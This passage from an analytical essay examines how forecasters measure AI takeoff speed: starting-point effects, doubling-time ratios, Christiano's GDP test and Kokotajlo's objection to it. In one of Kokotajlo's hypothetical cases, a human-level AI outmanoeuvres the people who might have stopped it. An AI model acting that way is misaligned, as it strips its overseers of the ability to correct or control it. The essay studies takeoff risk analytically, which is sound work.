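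The opposite error, missing an acceleration that has already begun, is also possible. Anthropic's strongest models were still unreleased when METR scored them, and if other companies also hold back their best models, progress could be accelerating at several of them before any public index shows it. METR's assessment so far covers only Anthropic. Outsiders could check for such an acceleration by measuring each company's internal models on the same tests, against the same baseline, with enough access to investigate the cause. McCandlish says that reviewers with more access will get a clearer picture, and Anthropic has separately committed to hosting outside evaluators.

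## How the chosen start changes the measured speed

Even if every AI company let outsiders test its internal models, forecasters could agree from the scores on how capable AI was in each month and still report very different takeoff speeds, because they started timing from different months. How much the starting month changes the measured speed depends on the shape of the growth, which is easiest to see in an invented example.

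### One history with five speeds

Suppose an AI system's ability starts at 1 and follows the curve

A(t) = 1/(1 − 0.1t)

where t is the time in years. This is the growth equation with r = 2, so ability grows faster than exponentially. It reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years. The curve would become infinite at ten years, so let the takeoff end at 100. Compare this accelerating system with one that also starts at 1 but simply doubles every year.

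| Ability when timing starts | Accelerating system: time to reach 100 | Accelerating system: average growth per year | Doubling system: time to reach 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.9 years | 1.6-fold | 6.6 years |
| 2 | 4.9 years | 2.2-fold | 5.6 years |
| 5 | 1.9 years | 4.8-fold | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 13-fold | 3.3 years |
| 50 | About five weeks | 1,024-fold | 1.0 year |

Starting the timing at 50 instead of 1 shortens the doubling system's takeoff to 15% of its original length and the accelerating system's to 1%. The doubling system takes a year for every doubling, so leaving out one doubling shortens its takeoff by a year. The accelerating system takes five years for its first doubling, two and a half for the next, then 15 months, and so on. Starting its timing at 2 therefore leaves out very little of the progress but five of the 9.9 years, more than half of the takeoff.

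The choice of start can reverse which system is measured as faster. The doubling system takes over three years less than the accelerating system to reach 100 when both are timed from 1, but the accelerating system takes less time when both are timed from 2.

A later start leaves less growth to measure, which shortens the duration. Forecasters can correct for this by quoting the average pace instead, but only for the doubling system, which grows twofold a year from any starting point. The accelerating system's average pace still ranges from 1.6-fold to 1,024-fold a year, depending on the start.

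The end point usually matters less when growth accelerates. Moving it from 100 to 1,000 adds 3.3 years to the doubling system's takeoff but only 33 days to the accelerating system's. Those 33 days make little difference if timing starts at 1, but they nearly double the measured length if it starts at 50.

### Why the curve has no knee

A graph of exponential growth does not show where to start measuring. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth starts slowly, but "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) objects that exponential curves do not have knees. The apparent bend moves when the curve is redrawn at a different scale, and it always appears near the right-hand edge, so people looking at a graph that ends today will always think that the knee has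 just happened.

On a square graph of the doubling system, we can define the knee as the point where the line climbs at 45 degrees. If the graph covers ten years, the knee comes shortly after year 7. If it covers twenty years of the same growth, the knee comes shortly after year 16, and at year 7 the line is still so close to the axis that it looks flat.

Modis (2012) makes the same criticism of Kurzweil in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He points out that the bend disappears on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, so an exponential curve becomes a straight line.

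Modis also looks for something real that Kurzweil's knee could stand for. He thinks natural growth always follows an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. When the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential is 15% above it, a gap he considers too large to miss. If the knee is the last moment when growth still looks exponential, at least a sevenfold increase remains before the ceiling. In his examples of American oil production, transistors on a chip and world population, the knee falls between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, which leaves at most a 14-fold increase.

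This gives the knee a definite meaning, but nobody can locate it without knowing the ceiling, which is hard to predict. Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at about a third of the population, but most of the world is now online. An S-curve has one natural landmark, its midpoint, but this is no use as the start of an explosion because absolute growth peaks there and then slows.

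The accelerating system also has a natural landmark, the date at which its ability would become infinite. It has no natural start, because its line on a logarithmic scale steepens steadily from the beginning. A sudden change in slope on that scale means that the growth rate has changed abruptly, so researchers can reasonably treat the breaks in trend of 2024 and 2025 as candidates for a start, but not the apparent bend in an ordinary graph.

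Changing the measure can also make growth look faster or slower. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports computer scientist Toby Walsh's argument that growth which looks exponential on one measure may look linear on another. The choice of measure affects only some definitions of takeoff. If takeoff runs from the release of one particular system to the release of another, its length is the same on any measure, but if it starts when a score has doubled, the measure matters a great deal. On a measure where scores of 1, 2 and 3 stand for abilities of 10, 100 and 1,000, a model has to become ten times as capable to double its score from 1 to 2.

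### The same calculation with real dates

The table uses 1 January 2030 as an illustrative end date for the takeoff, the point when AI far surpasses people at everything. It shows how long the takeoff lasts when measured from each of two breaks in trend and from one forecast milestone.

| Starting point | Date | Time until 1 January 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster growth on Epoch AI's capabilities index | April 2024 | 5.75 years |
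| Faster growth in Anthropic's own scores | October 2025 | 4.25 years |
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 | 1.5 years |

The longest takeoff is almost four times the length of the shortest. The date for the automated coder is Kokotajlo's median from April 2026, but later forecasts by him and his colleagues imply an automated coder by the end of 2027. If the end date stayed the same, the earlier coder would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to at least two years, making it look slower. In practice, an earlier coder would probably bring the end date forward as well.

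The choice of starting point doesn't change how long people have left to prepare. As of late November 2026, just over three years remain until the assumed end date. Measuring the takeoff from April 2024 makes it longer only by including years that have already passed.

#### Bostrom's speed bands

Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three broad categories in *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

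All three takeoffs in the table above are moderate, because the bands are so wide that moving the start by four years doesn't change the label. But if we count early computers as part of the explosion, as Tyler does, a takeoff that ends in 2030 is slow, because it has lasted most of a century.

The accelerating system can fall into any band, depending on the chosen start. The same curve would put its ability at 0.5 ten years before it reached 1, and a takeoff timed from that earlier point lasts 19.9 years. A takeoff timed from an ability of 10 lasts just under 11 months, and one timed from 84 lasts a week.

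Bostrom timed takeoff from a human baseline. Many people now use his terms "slow", "moderate" and "fast" without that starting point, and often with different durations in mind. Most people would consider a one-year takeoff fast, but it is moderate by Bostrom's definition.

### Published forecasts with several speeds

Real forecasts, such as Davidson's takeoff model, show the same effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between his 20% and 100% marks, and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

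These numbers give at least three takeoff speeds. The takeoff lasts about three years by Davidson's own definition, and up to four if it starts at 20% and ends with superhuman AI. If it starts at 100%, which is closer to Bostrom's definition, it lasts at most one year.

Davidson was modelling what people had called a slow takeoff, but he thought the name was wrong. Astral Codex Ten compares his forecast to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but far too steep to ski down safely. Progress can likewise be gradual, with no sudden jumps, and still be very fast, so calling it "slow" confuses two different properties.

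In *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that nobody would increase the computing power used for training. They then estimated when AI would reach three further levels. These include the superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher, and end with artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task. The table shows how long the rest of the takeoff lasts from each level, both in their median forecast and in the version of the *AI 2027* story in which companies keep racing.

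| Timing starts at | Median date | Time to superintelligence, by median dates | Time to superintelligence in the story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 13 months | 9 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 9 months | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 5 months | 1 month |

Even the 5 months in the table depends on how one calculates it. That figure is the gap between the median dates for the superintelligent researcher and for superintelligence. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulations, the median time between the two is only 0.16 years, or about two months. Both figures are correct, and they can differ because progress stalls for decades in some simulations, which skews the results.

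The forecast also shows why the choice of start matters so much when progress accelerates. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each stage would take if people did all the research without AI. Their medians were 4 years from coder to researcher, 19 years from researcher to superintelligent researcher, and 95 years for the last stage. With AI's help, they expected the same stages to take 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, because AI would speed up software progress 5-fold at the first level, 25-fold at the second, 250-fold at the third and 2,000-fold at the fourth.

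If we add up the medians, which is only a rough method, starting the clock at the superintelligent researcher leaves out almost 80% of the calendar time but only about 20% of the progress, measured in years of human work. The later start therefore makes this takeoff look about a fifth as long.

These estimates are largely guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies on intuitive judgment, and their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. That uncertainty is much larger than the difference any of these starting points makes. The choice of start can still mislead people, because it changes the headline number without anyone learning anything about AI.

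The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison because the model and settings stay the same while the starting point changes. With Lifland's settings, superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder in 26% of cases. When takeoff is timed from the superhuman coder, which is harder to reach, 38% of takeoffs are at least as fast as the median in the 2025 forecast, which was about a year. The later start probably explains most of the difference. Lifland raised the 26% to 30% to allow for things the model leaves out, and he gave a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives less than three years after the automated coder.

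### Agreeing on every date and disagreeing about "fast"

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both expect an automated coder in June 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in December 2027 and superintelligence in June 2029. Both also think AI research began to speed up in October 2025. Ana measures the takeoff from that speedup, gets three years and eight months, and calls it slow. Ben measures it from the superhuman researcher, gets 18 months, and calls it fast. They couldn't settle this disagreement with a bet, because they expect the same events in the same months.

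Two forecasters can also agree about speed but disagree about when every important event will happen. Suppose that Carla expects a superhuman researcher in December 2038 and superintelligence 18 months later. She and Ben both predict a fast takeoff of the same length, but a government would need to plan very differently depending on who is right about the dates.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra suggests that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean something milder by it than others do. A milder milestone comes earlier, so the time they expect between AGI and radical superintelligence looks longer than it would under a stricter definition. Two people may therefore seem to disagree about both when AGI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be, when they differ only in how they define AGI.

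Forecasters can avoid most of this by publishing a date for each mark and letting readers calculate the time between them. Ana and Ben would quickly see that they agree. But dates do not help when people disagree about whether a mark has been reached, as they do about Anthropic's threshold.

### Measures that need no starting point

Some measures of speed do not require a starting point. The simplest is the growth rate on a stated date, measured here over the preceding year. The accelerating system's growth rate is 20% at year 5, 50% at year 8, 100% at year 9 and 1,000% at year 9.9. The doubling system's rate is always 100%, so it grows five times as fast as the accelerating system at year 5, equally fast at year 9 and a tenth as fast at year 9.9.

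Cotra suggests applying a measure like this to physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Her baseline is the average pace of discovery and improvement over roughly the past 20 years. She then supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of science in these fields from mid-2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace would happen in each year after that.

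Her question separates the main views well. People who expect a fast takeoff think physical technology will change little during the months when AI is improving itself, then advance by centuries within months, weeks or even days. People who expect a slower takeoff think AI must also automate chip factories and other physical work before the feedback loop becomes strong, so technology would speed up earlier but take years to become unrecognisable. Sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or perhaps only keep it from slowing down. A forecast of "5 years of progress in 2030" is much more informative than a forecast of "slow takeoff".

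Doubling times can also be used to measure speed without choosing a start. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, that fraction describes the whole curve. It is 0.5 for the accelerating system and 1 for the doubling system, wherever one begins to count. According to the AI Futures Project, the fraction was about 0.7 in the 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027* for doublings of the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, once AI did all the research.

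In the project's later model, if AI's judgment about which experiments to run is the only thing that improves, the median ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter. The model also includes growing computing power, which makes actual takeoffs faster than the 1.2 suggests. This comparison shows how the forecasters changed their minds better than comparing two durations would, because it separates their view of the feedback loop from their choice of start and end.

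However, the fraction by which successive doubling times shrink describes only the shape of the growth. A system that takes 100 years to double the first time, and half as long for each doubling as for the one before, has the same fraction as the accelerating system but takes twenty times as long to grow by the same factor. A forecaster therefore has to give at least one actual doubling time, with its date, as well as the fraction.

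### Christiano's test

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known measure of takeoff speed that doesn't use a starting point. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling must come before a two-year doubling.

At 3% annual growth, which is close to the normal rate, output doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years, it has to grow by about 19% a year, and to double in one, by 100%. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore still be far faster than ordinary economic growth. He expected weaker AI to transform the economy before much stronger AI arrived, but he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

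Christiano's test measures how abruptly growth changes. If world output followed the accelerating system's curve, it would double between years 2 and 6, and would first double within a year between years 8 and 9. That takeoff is slow by this test, even though the economy would later double in five weeks. If output instead grew by 3% a year and then suddenly started doubling every year, it would have grown by only about 13% in the four years before the change. That takeoff is fast, even though growth never speeds up again.

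This test is sensible if the main concern is how much warning people get. In a slow takeoff, they would see growth rise for years before it became overwhelming, while in a fast one they would see nothing unusual until the year it happened. The test is less useful for finding out early which kind of takeoff is under way. A complete four-year doubling of output would show that the takeoff was slow, but it would take four years to observe. Nobody could confirm a fast takeoff until output had already doubled in a year. Neither doubling had happened by late 2026.

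### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo rejects the test in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). GDP, or gross domestic product, is the usual measure of economic output. He cares most about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI might cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but possibly through different abilities and after different delays. Economic growth might therefore speed up years before or after the point of no return.

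He gives several reasons why growth might come later. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day could guide a political faction but would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Speeding up the economy also requires designing products, testing them and building factories, which may take longer than seizing power. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it.

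Kokotajlo describes two imaginary cases in which Christiano's test gives what he considers the wrong answer:

- AI advances gradually, weaker systems make a lot of money, and there are plenty of warnings. But new technology takes years to spread through the economy, and by the time it does, far more powerful AI exists. Growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. The test calls this fast, although people had years to see it coming.
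- A government takes over the country's large computing centres and suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It soon outmanoeuvres the people who might have stopped it. But it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. The test calls this slow, although the decisive events were over in a short time.

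Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thinks no one else could easily have changed that by then. World output did not start to grow quickly until around 1850. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy, a reader replied that growth was already picking up by 1700, citing world population growth of 0.18% a year, twice the rate of an earlier period. This weakens the precedent only slightly, because a population growing at 0.18% a year takes almost 400 years to double, and hardly anyone alive at the time could have noticed. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth should speed up there first.

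#### What defenders of the test can say

Christiano was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, he argued that companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier products. They could then deploy each generation of AI widely enough to speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrives. This is plausible for software, which a company can sell to millions of customers within weeks, but less so for factories, medicine or construction, where physical work and approvals take much of the time.

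A related worry is that AI may have no visible effect on output until it is nearly powerful enough to transform everything. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* suggests that AI could then develop slowly as a technology but show up suddenly in economic figures. A reply to that post uses simple arithmetic to show that a late effect need not be sudden. Suppose AI can do the same work as people, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total then rises from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before AI output reached 100% of human output, it was only about 1%, so the total rose from about 1 to 2 over those four years. Normal growth in human output is enough to complete that doubling, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

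The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI output triples every year, and a small change in that growth rate is enough to change the verdict. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would take the total from 1.5 to 3. The total would have grown by only about half in the four years before that, plus some normal growth, so the takeoff would count as fast.

Todd's figures show revenue at leading AI companies growing more than fourfold a year since the start of 2025. If AI output kept growing at that rate until it rivalled human output, the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test. But revenue is not the same as output, and growth rates usually fall as an industry gets bigger. AI would also have to become a good substitute for nearly all human work, which the simple model assumes from the beginning.

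Output figures can also hide enormous progress, because statisticians add up different goods, including those that AI does not make cheaper. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI makes ten times cheaper and half on things whose prices stay the same. The same basket now costs 55% as much, so people can buy about 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, a further thousandfold improvement, they can still buy only about twice as many. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* argues that regulation could have a similar effect, since very strong AI could exist for some time without making most people richer if governments keep it out of housing and medicine.

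Kokotajlo would rather call a takeoff slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, there are smaller failures to learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread alarm about the risks, and several leading projects instead of one or two, and the world already looks strange. He admits that this is imprecise but prefers it to a precise measure of the wrong thing. His list captures what people hope to gain from a slow takeoff, but forecasters who use it have to agree on when the point of no return came, which would be at least as hard to date as the start of an intelligence explosion. Christiano's test is a poor guide to when people might lose control of AI, but economists could check its result from published figures.
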